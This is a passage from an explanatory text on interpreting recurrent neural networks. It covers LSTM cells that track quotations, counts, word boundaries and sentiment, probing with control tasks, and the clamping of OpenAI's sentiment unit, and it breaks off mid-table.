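Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on short patterns and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every step, and nothing in the weights represents the 100-character limit. But generalisation isn't guaranteed. The first version of the toy quotation cell failed on long quotations, and a trained cell could similarly handle every quotation that fits within the limit but fail on longer ones.

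One solution is a forget gate very close to 1. Another is a cell that keeps refreshing itself. Let the output gate be 1, and let

$$f = 0.99, \quad i = 0.01, \quad g = \tanh(5h)$$

where $h$ is the cell's own previous hidden value. If the memory is at 1, then $h$ is 0.76 and $g$ is 0.999, so the next memory value is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.999$, which is again almost exactly 1. Each step restores what the forget gate removed. The same happens at −1 with the signs reversed. The cell can therefore stay at either value indefinitely, with +1 meaning "inside" and −1 "outside", until a quotation mark overrides the settings. Without the refreshing, a memory of 1 would fall to 0.1 over 230 characters.

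Hermans and Schrauwen had already proposed an explanation of this second kind in 2013, in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained recurrent networks without gates on 250-character sequences from Wikipedia. In one test passage, the top layer's contribution to the score for a closing parenthesis stayed high throughout the 296 characters inside the parentheses, then dropped as soon as the parenthesis closed. They concluded that the network had learned an "attractor-like state", one it tends to stay in or return to, instead of memorising phrases of particular lengths.

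Hermans and Schrauwen also recorded where this memory failed. The score fell at a full stop, although full stops in abbreviations such as "e.g." did not lower it. It never rose when a sentence began with a parenthesis, and the network could not handle nested parentheses. The network was therefore tracking something closer to "inside a parenthesis within the current sentence", a narrower ability than the single long example would have suggested. Their study looked at whole layers, so its evidence does not concern any one unit. Karpathy and colleagues published no similar list of failures for their cells.

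### What the gates showed

Karpathy and colleagues also recorded the gates of every cell while the network processed the test text. They called a gate *left-saturated* when its value was below 0.1 and *right-saturated* when it was above 0.9, then plotted how often each gate was in each state. Unlike the coloured passages, these plots include all the cells.

Several cells had forget gates that were right-saturated (close to 1) almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues described these cells as nearly perfect *integrators*, because each cell's memory is a running sum of every update to it, like a handwriting unit that adds up pen offsets.

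A threshold of 0.9 is loose for this purpose, though. All the gates in the next table count as right-saturated:

| Forget gate held at | Memory left after 20 characters | After 70 | After 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 15% | 0.1% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 82% | 49% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 93% | 79% |

A cell whose forget gate stayed at 0.91 would remember a few words at most. The statistic therefore identifies cells that might have a long memory, but the exact gate values are needed to tell which do. It also can't distinguish a true integrator from a quotation cell that clears its memory at each closing mark, because if quotations end less than once per hundred characters, the quotation cell's forget gate is open more than 99% of the time.

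No cell's forget gate was consistently near 0, so no cell depended only on its current input. No output gate was always open or always closed, so each cell's contribution to the hidden state varied with the text. In the first layer, the gates were mostly at intermediate values, and Karpathy and colleagues said they struggled to explain why.

Karpathy and colleagues also plotted how often $\tanh(c)$, where $c$ is a cell's memory value, took each value in 20 randomly chosen cells. They found peaks at 0.76 and −0.76. These are $\tanh(1)$ and $\tanh(-1)$, the values a cell reaches if it clears its memory and then writes as much as it can in one step, as the toy quotation cell does at an opening mark. Because the cells were chosen at random, the peaks are better evidence than the coloured passages that this kind of switching was common, but they do not show which features of the text triggered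 it.

### Comparison with a model that sees 20 characters

To test whether the networks use distant text, Karpathy and colleagues compared them with *n-gram models*, which predict the next character from how often each character followed the same $n$ characters in the training text. In their numbering, a 20-gram model can use only the previous 20 characters. The table gives the average loss on test text, where lower is better. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory value.

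| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 7-gram | 1.194 | 0.982 |
| 20-gram | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

Karpathy and colleagues reported a loss of 1.077 on the novel for their best recurrent network, against 1.195 for a 20-gram model. That network was a GRU, while the pictured cells came from LSTMs, but the best LSTM reached 1.082, so the comparison hardly changes. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct character is 0.30 for the 20-gram model and 0.34 for either network.

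Overall loss is weak evidence of long memory. On *War and Peace*, the n-gram loss stops improving at seven characters, because most longer strings occur only once in a novel of this size and counting them barely improves the model's predictions. The 20-gram model therefore falls far short of the best possible predictions from 20 characters, and a network could beat it by using the same short context better. Karpathy and colleagues raised a similar worry about the n-gram method, and in their 2016 workshop version they called the result "weak evidence". A cleaner test would be to reset the LSTM's state 20 characters before each prediction and measure how much worse its predictions become.

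In *War and Peace*, the LSTM had its largest advantage over the 20-gram model on the carriage return, the character that ends a line. Carriage returns occur about every 70 characters, so the previous one is usually outside the 20-gram model's context. That model therefore has little basis for predicting whether a space or a new line will follow a word.

Karpathy and colleagues measured the average probability a model gave to a character when that character occurred. A model could score well on carriage returns by predicting them far too often, but it would then score worse on spaces. The LSTM's largest advantage was on carriage returns, followed by spaces and then quotation marks. Its advantage on both carriage returns and spaces is hard to explain unless the network has some information about how far along the line it is.

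In the Linux code, closing braces were among the characters on which the LSTM most outperformed the 20-gram model. A closing brace ends a block of code and can come hundreds of characters after the matching opening brace. Karpathy and colleagues grouped closing braces by this distance and found that the LSTM gave them a higher probability than the 20-gram model did at every distance. The difference grew with distance up to about 60 characters and then stayed roughly constant, which they took as a possible sign that the LSTM has trouble keeping track of braces for longer.

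But perfect memory would also produce a constant lead. The opening brace drops out of the 20-gram model's context after 20 characters. If the LSTM always retained it, its lead would be about the same at 100 characters as at 300, whereas a loss of that information would shrink the lead. The rise between 20 and 60 characters needs another explanation, since the opening brace is already outside the 20-gram model's context. Short and long blocks may differ in their last few characters, such as the indentation before the closing brace, which are available to both models.

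### Larger networks mostly improved at short range

Karpathy and colleagues also asked which mistakes disappear when a network gets larger. They counted a character as an error if the network gave it a probability below 0.5. On about 330,000 test characters from *War and Peace*, a small LSTM made 184,000 errors, and one with 26 times as many parameters made 140,000.

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" sorted the errors into categories. The first contained errors on characters that at least one n-gram model, using between one and nine characters of context, predicted correctly. These short-range errors accounted for 36,000 of the 44,000 that the larger network removed. Errors assigned to punctuation barely changed, falling from 8,728 to 8,544.

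The order of the categories affects the counts, because an error that fits several is counted only in the first. Still, most of the larger network's improvement came from predictions that needed no long memory. A lower loss in a larger network is therefore poor evidence that it has more or better cells for quotations and line length. Karpathy and colleagues did not report whether the small network, with two layers of 45 units, had such cells. If it did, that would suggest they are among the first things a network learns.

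### From the network to the cell

The carriage returns show that the LSTM uses information about its position in the line. The coloured text shows a cell whose memory follows that position. Karpathy and colleagues connected the two by writing that the cell "seems particularly well-tuned for this specific task". The cell may well be, but neither observation establishes that the network uses it to predict line breaks. A few dozen other cells, each decaying at its own rate after a line break, could carry the same information and determine the prediction, with the pictured cell having little effect.

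Clamping the cell would test whether the network uses it to track position in the line. If it does, holding the cell at its start-of-line value should make line breaks less likely, and holding it at its end-of-line value should make them more likely. The probabilities of other characters should change much less. Ablating the cell should be compared with removing randomly chosen units, because any damage to a network may hurt its predictions. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) made this kind of comparison in a word-level LSTM, removing either ten units that the study classed as integrators or ten random units from the same layer.

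Researchers have since carried out such interventions for line breaks in a transformer. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. A linear probe on the model's internal activations predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This result is consistent with the model storing the count as a single number along one direction, but does not establish that it does.

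Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the curve's variation. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activations that represented the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

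A transformer can access earlier text directly, so this result does not show how the LSTM did it, but it does show that a probe can make a quantity appear one-dimensional when the model stores it in a more complicated form. A cell that declines smoothly along each line could likewise be one component of a larger pattern.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) went further and isolated an entire mechanism for matching quotation marks. It studied transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. One model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A pruning method reduced the parts needed for this to 12 nodes, such as single neurons, and 9 connections between them, which together did the task almost perfectly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined the circuit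 more closely and identified one neuron that responds to double quotes and another that responds to single quotes.

When the model needs the closing mark, this circuit uses attention to copy the type of the opening mark, so nothing in it has to stay active for the length of the string. An LSTM cannot access earlier positions directly and must carry the information through every step. The forced sparsity also makes neurons with simple roles easier to find, so the circuit is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary networks.

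### Checking a group of cells against other passages

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented an interactive tool for checking whether the cells seen in one coloured passage behave the same way elsewhere. The tool starts from a stretch of text, whereas the handwriting heatmap started by showing all the cells at once.

The user selects a range of words and a threshold $\ell$. The tool finds the set $S_1$ of units whose values stay at or above the threshold throughout the range. The user can also require these units to be below it just before or just after, which excludes units that are on nearly all the time. For every other candidate passage, running from step $a$ to step $b$, the tool then finds the corresponding set:

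$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \geq \ell \text{ for every } t \text{ from } a \text{ to } b\}$$

It ranks the passages by how many units $S_1$ and $S_2$ share. Among passages with equal overlap, those with fewer additional active units come first. Suppose the selection activates units 3, 17 and 40. A passage that activates only those three units ranks above one that also activates unit 90, and both rank above a passage that activates only 3 and 17. The user sees the top 50 matches alongside labels such as parts of speech, and can judge what the matches have in common.

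Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested parentheses, in which each digit gives the current depth of nesting. When they selected the start of a stretch at depth four, the matches were other depth-four stretches of varying length. Some of these were empty parentheses, so the units were not simply responding to the digit 4.

Strobelt and colleagues next applied the tool to a network trained to predict words in the *Wall Street Journal*. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, though they began with different words, and selecting the start of a verb phrase returned mostly verb phrases. This suggested that the network distinguishes the two kinds of phrase, but they wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis, so they tested it separately. They computed the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase in a labelled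 collection and plotted the sets in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase formed separate groups, so the network does distinguish them in some way. It may do so only by the part of speech of the latest words, since noun phrases often contain articles and adjectives and verb phrases often begin with auxiliaries.

The matching misses two kinds of evidence. A list of the best matches leaves out noun phrases that failed to match, so it can't show that the selected units are usually on in noun phrases unless someone also checks the missing ones. The threshold also selects only units with high values. A unit's sign is arbitrary, so a unit that is strongly negative inside every quotation is as informative as one that is strongly positive, but the tool would leave the negative unit out of the set.

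After examining many networks, Strobelt and colleagues reported that single units with a clear meaning were rare in networks trained on text and biological sequences, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. They were easier to find in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one unit turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues linked this to the music's regular long-term structure. Quotations and brackets are also unusually regular for text, because they start and end at definite characters, and a network that tracks whether it is inside one can predict a closing mark.

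## Units that count and units that mark word boundaries

Counting is better than quotation marks for testing single units, because every step has one correct count to compare with a unit's activation. Artificial strings make the test even simpler, since the researcher decides what the network has to count.

### How one cell can count

The usual strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, written $a^n b^n$. A network that accepts "aaabbb" and rejects "aaabb" must have some record of how many b's are still missing. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, worked out how a single LSTM cell can keep that record. With the forget gate and the input gate both at 1, the memory equation becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + g$. If the candidate $g$ is +1 for every a and −1 for every b, the memory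 is the number of unmatched a's:

| Character | $g$ | Memory $c_t$ | $\tanh(c_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 0.995 |
| b | −1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| b | −1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The cell holds its count if only the input gate drops to 0, and it resets to zero if the forget gate does too. Weiss and colleagues argued that a network can reach and maintain these settings fairly easily because they all lie at the ends of the gates' range.

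As with the indentation cell, tanh squeezes the larger counts together. This does no harm for $a^n b^n$, where the counter only has to show whether the count has returned to zero. The network must separately record that the b's have begun, because the invalid string "abab" also brings the counter back to zero.

A GRU cannot count this way, because a single gate $z$ controls both how much it keeps and how much it writes:

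$$h_t = z \, h_{t-1} + (1-z) \, \tilde{h}_t$$

A GRU unit's new value always lies between its old value and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, so it never leaves the range from −1 to 1. A GRU can store a limited count in that range, but only by holding its gates at precise intermediate values. At least for counting, then, the GRU is not equivalent to the LSTM, although the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that people often treat it as an equivalent that needs less computation.

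### Counters in trained networks

In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber reported that LSTM networks can learn $a^n b^n c^n$, the language of strings with some number of a's followed by equal numbers of b's and c's. To their knowledge, no recurrent network had done so before. According to *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018), these early experiments trained networks on small values of $n$ and tested them on larger ones, so that memorising strings would not help.

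*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, described networks with only two memory cells that learned strings of the form $a^n b^n c^n$. Generally, one cell counted up on a and down on b, while the other counted up on b and down on c. After ordinary training on strings with $n$ up to 10, the networks handled $n$ up to 28 on average. Training with $n$ up to 40 was enough for them to handle every $n$ up to 500, the largest value tested.

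Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each on strings with $n$ up to 100 for $a^n b^n$ and up to 50 for $a^n b^n c^n$. They tested the networks on 1,000 strings per language, in which the number of each letter differed from a common $n$ by at most two. The LSTM's classification accuracy was 100% on $a^n b^n$ and 98.6% on $a^n b^n c^n$, while the GRU's was 87.0% and 86.9%.

On $a^n b^n$ the LSTM was reliable up to $n = 256$. Beyond that it rejected the correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many. Weiss and colleagues attributed this to gates that never quite reach 0 or 1, and gave the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b. After 60 of each, the cell still holds 0.6. One more b takes it to −0.38, which is closer to zero, so a network that accepts the string with the final value nearest zero would accept 61 b's instead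 of 60. By the same reasoning, a difference of about 0.002 between the amounts added and subtracted per pair would produce the first errors near 256.

These errors are good evidence that the network counts, but a count spread over several units could drift in the same way. To show that single units do the counting, Weiss and colleagues relied on a plot of activations, again judged by eye, and did not ablate the counting units. The plot is more convincing than a few coloured cells from a large network because it shows all ten units and the theory had predicted what a counter would look like.

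In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM with only one unit, so there was no question of which unit did the counting. The task was balanced parentheses, where the number of open parentheses can rise and fall any number of times. At each step the network had to predict which parentheses could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. The network succeeded, so its one unit must hold the count, and the network must use it. One unit can therefore be enough, and training can find the solution. The result doesn't show that a network with hundreds of units would keep the count in just one of them.

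When the networks had three units and were trained on strings of up to 50 characters, the LSTMs were also nearly perfect on strings of 52 to 100 characters, with a median score of 100%, compared with 84% for GRUs and 7% for plain recurrent networks. When the strings had two kinds of bracket that had to nest properly, however, even the LSTMs had a median of 0.2% on the longer strings. Counters cannot solve that task because "([" and "[(" both leave one bracket of each kind open, but a different one has to close first.

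### Counting words in translation

Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, looked for counters in a neural translation system. In such systems at the time, one recurrent network read the source sentence and passed its final state to another, which wrote the translation. According to *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), they found a hidden unit whose activation fell with each source word and rose again with each translated word. This is the $a^n b^n$ counter with its sign reversed. When the activation returns to its starting value, the translation is about as long as the source.

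Shi, Knight and Yuret attributed control of length to a collection of units rather than to one. A small set of units should fit length better than its best member, even if every member does the same thing. Suppose five units each equal the true count plus an independent error with a quarter of the count's variance. One unit then explains 80% of the variance in length ($R^2 = 0.8$), and the average of all five explains 95%. The fit could also improve because the units do different jobs, such as one following short sentences and another long ones. A better fit alone does not show which explanation is correct, or that the network uses all five units.

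*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* cites a 2019 study by Stahlberg and Byrne, who searched for the single most probable translation of each sentence and found that up to half of these were empty, although counting units might be expected to keep a translation system from stopping too early. This does not refute the 2016 finding, which concerned a different system, and an empty translation can be the most probable one even if the network gives a very low probability to stopping immediately. For example, if the end marker has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first step, the empty translation scores 0.0001, while a 20-word translation whose words have a probability of 0.6 each scores less than 0.00004.

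### A "word unit" in a network that sees spaces

Words in ordinary text vary in length, so a network can't find their ends by counting. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM with 256 units on seven million characters of English Wikipedia. For each unit, they collected the five contexts that produced its largest activations, positive or negative. They thought about 40 units (16%) looked meaningful. Karpathy had guessed 5% for his networks, but neither figure is based on a stated criterion, so the difference means little.

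One unit often peaked at the ends of words, and also after "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez called it the word unit and considered whether it recognised familiar complete strings or predicted that a space came next. The second explanation would be less interesting, since a network trained to predict characters needs to predict spaces anyway.

They rejected the rival explanation for two reasons. The unit did not peak at a closing bracket, even though a space usually follows one. Over the whole training text, the correlation between the unit's activation and the network's probability for a following space was only 0.08. A unit that simply encoded that probability would have a correlation near 1 or −1, so this result rules out the simplest version of the explanation.

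But it is also awkward for the explanation they preferred. Let $s$ be 1 if a space really follows and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the network's probability for a space. Training removes any pattern in the error $s - p$ that the output layer could have corrected using the unit's activation $u$. In a well-trained network $u$ is therefore almost uncorrelated with that error, which means that

$$\text{cov}(u, s) \approx \text{cov}(u, p)$$

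Since $p$ varies no more than $s$ does, the unit's correlation with real spaces cannot be much above 0.08 either. Most English words end at a space, so the correlation would be far higher if the unit reliably marked the ends of words.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez ranked contexts by the size of the activation, ignoring its sign, which may explain the discrepancy. If the unit marks some words with large positive values and others with large negative ones, the two would cancel in an ordinary correlation. Correlating the absolute activation with the presence of a space would test this explanation. If it is wrong, the few displayed examples make the unit look more reliable than it is, as with Bau and colleagues' tense unit.

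The network as a whole encodes information about word endings. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez kept its weights fixed and trained a second LSTM on its states to mark the boundaries of *morphemes*, the meaningful parts of words. This probe found the ends of words with an F1 score of 90.9. Inside words, it scored 68.9 on boundaries where a word could have ended, as in "drink+ing", but only 27.6 on others, as in "dis+like". These scores support their conclusion that what the network learns about morphemes is largely an extension of what it learns about words. Because the probe read all 256 units, its scores don't show how much the word unit contributes.

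### Boundary units in text without spaces

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, ruled out the rival explanation by deleting every space from the training text. They trained character-level networks on the English, German and Italian Wikipedias, then computed each hidden unit's correlation with a label that was 1 at the last character of a word and 0 elsewhere. They used 10,000 positions, half of them word endings.

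The best LSTM units had correlations with word boundaries of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. These values are too high to be due to luck, since the best of 3,000 unrelated units would reach only about 0.04 with 10,000 positions. The sample was split evenly between characters that end a word and characters that don't, but this doesn't affect the result much. In running English text, where roughly one character in five ends a word, the correlation of 0.58 would fall to about 0.5.

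In an early version of their analysis, Hahn and Baroni found no boundary units because they counted only correlations above 0.70. They found some after a reviewer encouraged them to look again. Whether a network is said to have a boundary unit can therefore depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

They next measured how well each best unit detects word endings. They trained a single-threshold classifier on that unit alone and another classifier on the full hidden state, using 1,000 characters to train each and a million to test it. One experiment used ordinary running text for testing. In the other, half the test positions were word endings, so guessing would score 50%, and none of the test words had appeared in the classifier's training data.

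| Network | F1 on running text: one unit | Full state | Accuracy on new words: one unit | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| LSTM, German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| LSTM, Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Plain network, English | 65.6 | 90.5 | 65.9 | 76.8 |
| Plain network, German | 70.4 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| Plain network, Italian | 71.3 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 75.9 |

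### Reading one unit's score against the full state

In the plain recurrent network trained on English, the best single unit scores 65.6 on running text, while the full state scores 90.5. The full state therefore encodes word boundaries much better than any one unit does, and the single-unit score alone could make the network seem worse at tracking them than it is. In the English LSTM, one unit comes within about five points of the full state. Hahn and Baroni concluded that tracking boundaries is important enough for the network to develop a specialised unit for it.

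The gap is wider on new words, where the English unit is wrong 22.5% of the time and the full state is wrong 10% of the time, so the rest of the state contains a good deal of information that the unit lacks.

In German the single unit scores higher than the full state, 80.8 to 79.7. The full state includes the unit, so it holds at least as much information. It probably scored lower because its classifier had to set more than 1,000 weights from 1,000 examples. Hahn and Baroni had also used 10,000 labelled positions to choose the unit, an advantage the full-state classifier did not have. A full-state score is therefore a lower limit on what the state contains, and a small gap between the two scores can come from a poorly trained full-state classifier as well as from a very good unit.

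A small gap also doesn't show that the unit is the only one carrying the information, and the same was true of Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit. Hahn and Baroni found very few units with high correlations, but many weakly correlated units can together be as informative as one strong one. Retraining the classifier without the unit would test whether the other units carry the information too, and ablating the unit would test whether the LSTM uses it.

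The unit's errors help show what it tracks. In German, 24 of the 30 most common missed boundaries were inside sequences of grammatical words or very frequent items, such as "bis zu" ("up to"), and three were inside city names such as "Los Angeles". False boundaries often followed parts that recur in many words, such as "haupt" ("main") in "Hauptstadt" ("capital"). Hahn and Baroni concluded that the unit responds to several kinds of salient linguistic boundary, not only the ends of words.

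The same errors would also fit a unit that tracks how uncertain the next character is. After "haupt" a German text can continue in many ways, while after "Los" the next letters are nearly certain. Deleting the spaces rules out a unit that predicts spaces, but not one that tracks uncertainty. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's approach could test this by correlating the unit with the uncertainty of the network's own predictions, then checking whether it still distinguishes boundaries from other positions with equal uncertainty. Hahn and Baroni did not report such a test.

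### Control tasks

A full-state probe can also score too high. With enough weights, it can recognise individual words from the state and memorise the right answer for each, even if the network never computed the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising the labels. They called the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*. Selectivity in this sense is a property of a probe, not of a unit.

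The probes for parts of speech were tested on ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the units, and the MLP probe is a small neural network. The untrained network had the same word vectors as ELMo but random LSTM weights.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
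| MLP, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

All four have almost the same accuracy. But the MLP memorised nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. The first layer has higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes there can exploit this.

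A single threshold on one unit can only divide activations into high and low, so it could not memorise thousands of random labels. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain Hahn and Baroni's one-unit scores. It may explain some of the full state's lead on running text, where the classifier could recognise familiar words. But the English full state also leads by 12.5 points on words the classifier had not seen, and memorised words cannot account for that lead.

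Later work disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked probes misleadingly. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, so it looked like the least selective probe, although a separate comparison had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, and reported that this measure does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

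Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design the random labels to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would recover an answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

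## The sentiment unit: prediction, removal and control

Hahn and Baroni measured how well a boundary unit predicts the ends of words, but they did not intervene on it. Researchers have tested the sentiment unit of Radford and colleagues in more ways. They used it as a classifier, left it out of a classifier, retrained the network to see whether the unit would reappear, and fixed its value while the network generated text. Two of the results seem to contradict each other. Fixing the unit's value suggests that it controls sentiment, but leaving it out suggests that a classifier can detect sentiment just as well without it.

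### From 82 million reviews to one unit

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict text would learn features useful for classifying reviews. They trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion characters. The network was a *multiplicative LSTM*, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current character. It had a single layer of 4,096 units, and one pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

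To classify a new text, the researchers ran the network over it, took the tanh of every unit's final memory value, and gave these 4,096 numbers to a linear classifier. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models.

The classifier had an *L1 penalty*, which means that its training minimised

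$$\text{error on the labelled texts} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{4096} |w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on unit $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight has a cost, so the classifier gives a weight of zero to units it can do without. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, recounts that the classifier used surprisingly few units. When the researchers looked into this, they found one unit that predicted sentiment very well by itself.

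An L1 penalty is a good way to find such a unit, but it can't show that the other units lack the information. Suppose unit A is +1 after favourable reviews and −1 after unfavourable ones, unit B is +0.5 and −0.5 after the same reviews, and the classifier needs a score of +2 or −2. It can reach that score with a weight of 2 on A alone, a weight of 4 on B alone, or a mixture whose total weight is in between. The L1 penalty is proportional to the total absolute weight, so it is smallest when the classifier uses only A, although B is just as informative. A penalty on squared weights would be smallest when the classifier uses both units, with weights of 1.6 on A and 0.8 on B.

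### What the unit follows

Radford and colleagues plotted the unit's final value for reviews from IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. The values formed two clearly separated humps, one for favourable and one for unfavourable reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, slightly more than a strong earlier classifier trained on labelled word sequences (91.87%), though the best system of the time reached 94.09%.

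"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" coloured six reviews by the unit's value at each character and described the unit as an estimate of the *local* sentiment. It drew the six at random from 100 "high contrast" reviews, so the pictures probably leave out reviews on which the unit responded weakly. OpenAI pointed out that words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted the value sharply. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence. The second drop shows that the unit did not react only to emotional words, because "in the film" expresses no sentiment.

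If the unit tracks local sentiment, its final value should depend heavily on how a review ends. Radford and colleagues suspected this of the whole network, because its advantage over other systems shrank on longer texts. Donnelly and Roegiest tested it by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review. Their classifier read the final values of all 4,096 units. The table gives its accuracy in percent, with MR standing for short film reviews and CR for customer reviews of products:

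| Test set | Nothing added | "Wonderful" | "Terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 |
| MR | 87.52 | 57.22 | 59.52 |
| CR | 91.38 | 77.06 | 48.01 |
| IMDB, one word added | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 |
| IMDB, ten words added | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 |

Appending one "Wonderful" cut accuracy on SST to 52.17%, about what a classifier would score by calling every sentence positive. A similar drop on IMDB, where reviews are roughly ten times as long, took ten added words. Some of the altered sentences are arguably ambiguous, since a complaint followed by "Wonderful" could be sarcastic or mixed. But when Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's value over the whole review instead of taking the last one, accuracy on SST with "Wonderful" added was 89.13%, so the network had represented the earlier sentiment but largely lost it by the final state.

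The test does not isolate the sentiment unit, because the classifier had access to every unit. It does show that a high score on ordinary reviews could come from tracking the sentiment of recent text, which usually matches that of the whole review.

### Weaker results outside product and film reviews

The network performed worse the more a text differed from its training data. On Yelp, which has reviews of restaurants and other businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using ten thousand times as many added only a little over one percentage point. With the full dataset of 598,000 reviews, Radford and colleagues reached 95.22%, slightly less than the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only the 500,000 most frequent short sequences of words.

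The paper suggests three possible causes. Amazon reviews rarely discuss hospitality or atmosphere, so the network may not have learned to represent them. Its focus on the last few sentences lowers accuracy more on long reviews. A linear classifier on fixed features also eventually stops improving as labels are added.

The network had no clear advantage in telling subjective from objective sentences, and it did poorly at judging how closely two image captions were related in meaning. All these results come from the full set of units. They show that the network had learned largely about reviews, which limits how far anyone should generalise from the sentiment unit.

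### Holding the unit at +1 or −1

In their clamping test, Radford and colleagues published five random samples for each setting and did not score them. The positive samples include "Best hammock ever!" and the negative ones include "A waste of time and money."

The negative samples are much better evidence than the positive ones that the clamp worked. The training data contained over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. If an unclamped network wrote favourable and unfavourable reviews in a ratio of five to one, five samples would all be favourable 40% of the time, but all unfavourable only about once in 7,800 attempts. One of the negative samples does start with "Great little item" before it turns to complaints.

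The unit also never reaches +1 or −1 by itself, because an LSTM's hidden values always stay strictly between those limits. The samples show the effect of keeping the unit at the edge of its range for a whole review. Smaller, ordinary changes in its value could have much less effect.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, did measure the effect of clamping the sentiment unit. They were studying how easily someone could flood a shopping site with fake reviews. They gave a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units a real review to continue, then used a separate classifier to check whether the new text had the same sentiment. In one condition they also set the sentiment unit to +1 or −1. Each figure below is the percentage of 20,000 generated reviews that kept the original sentiment, with its standard error. GPT-2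 is an early transformer language model from OpenAI.

| Generator | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative LSTM, no clamp | 63.2 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 1.3 |
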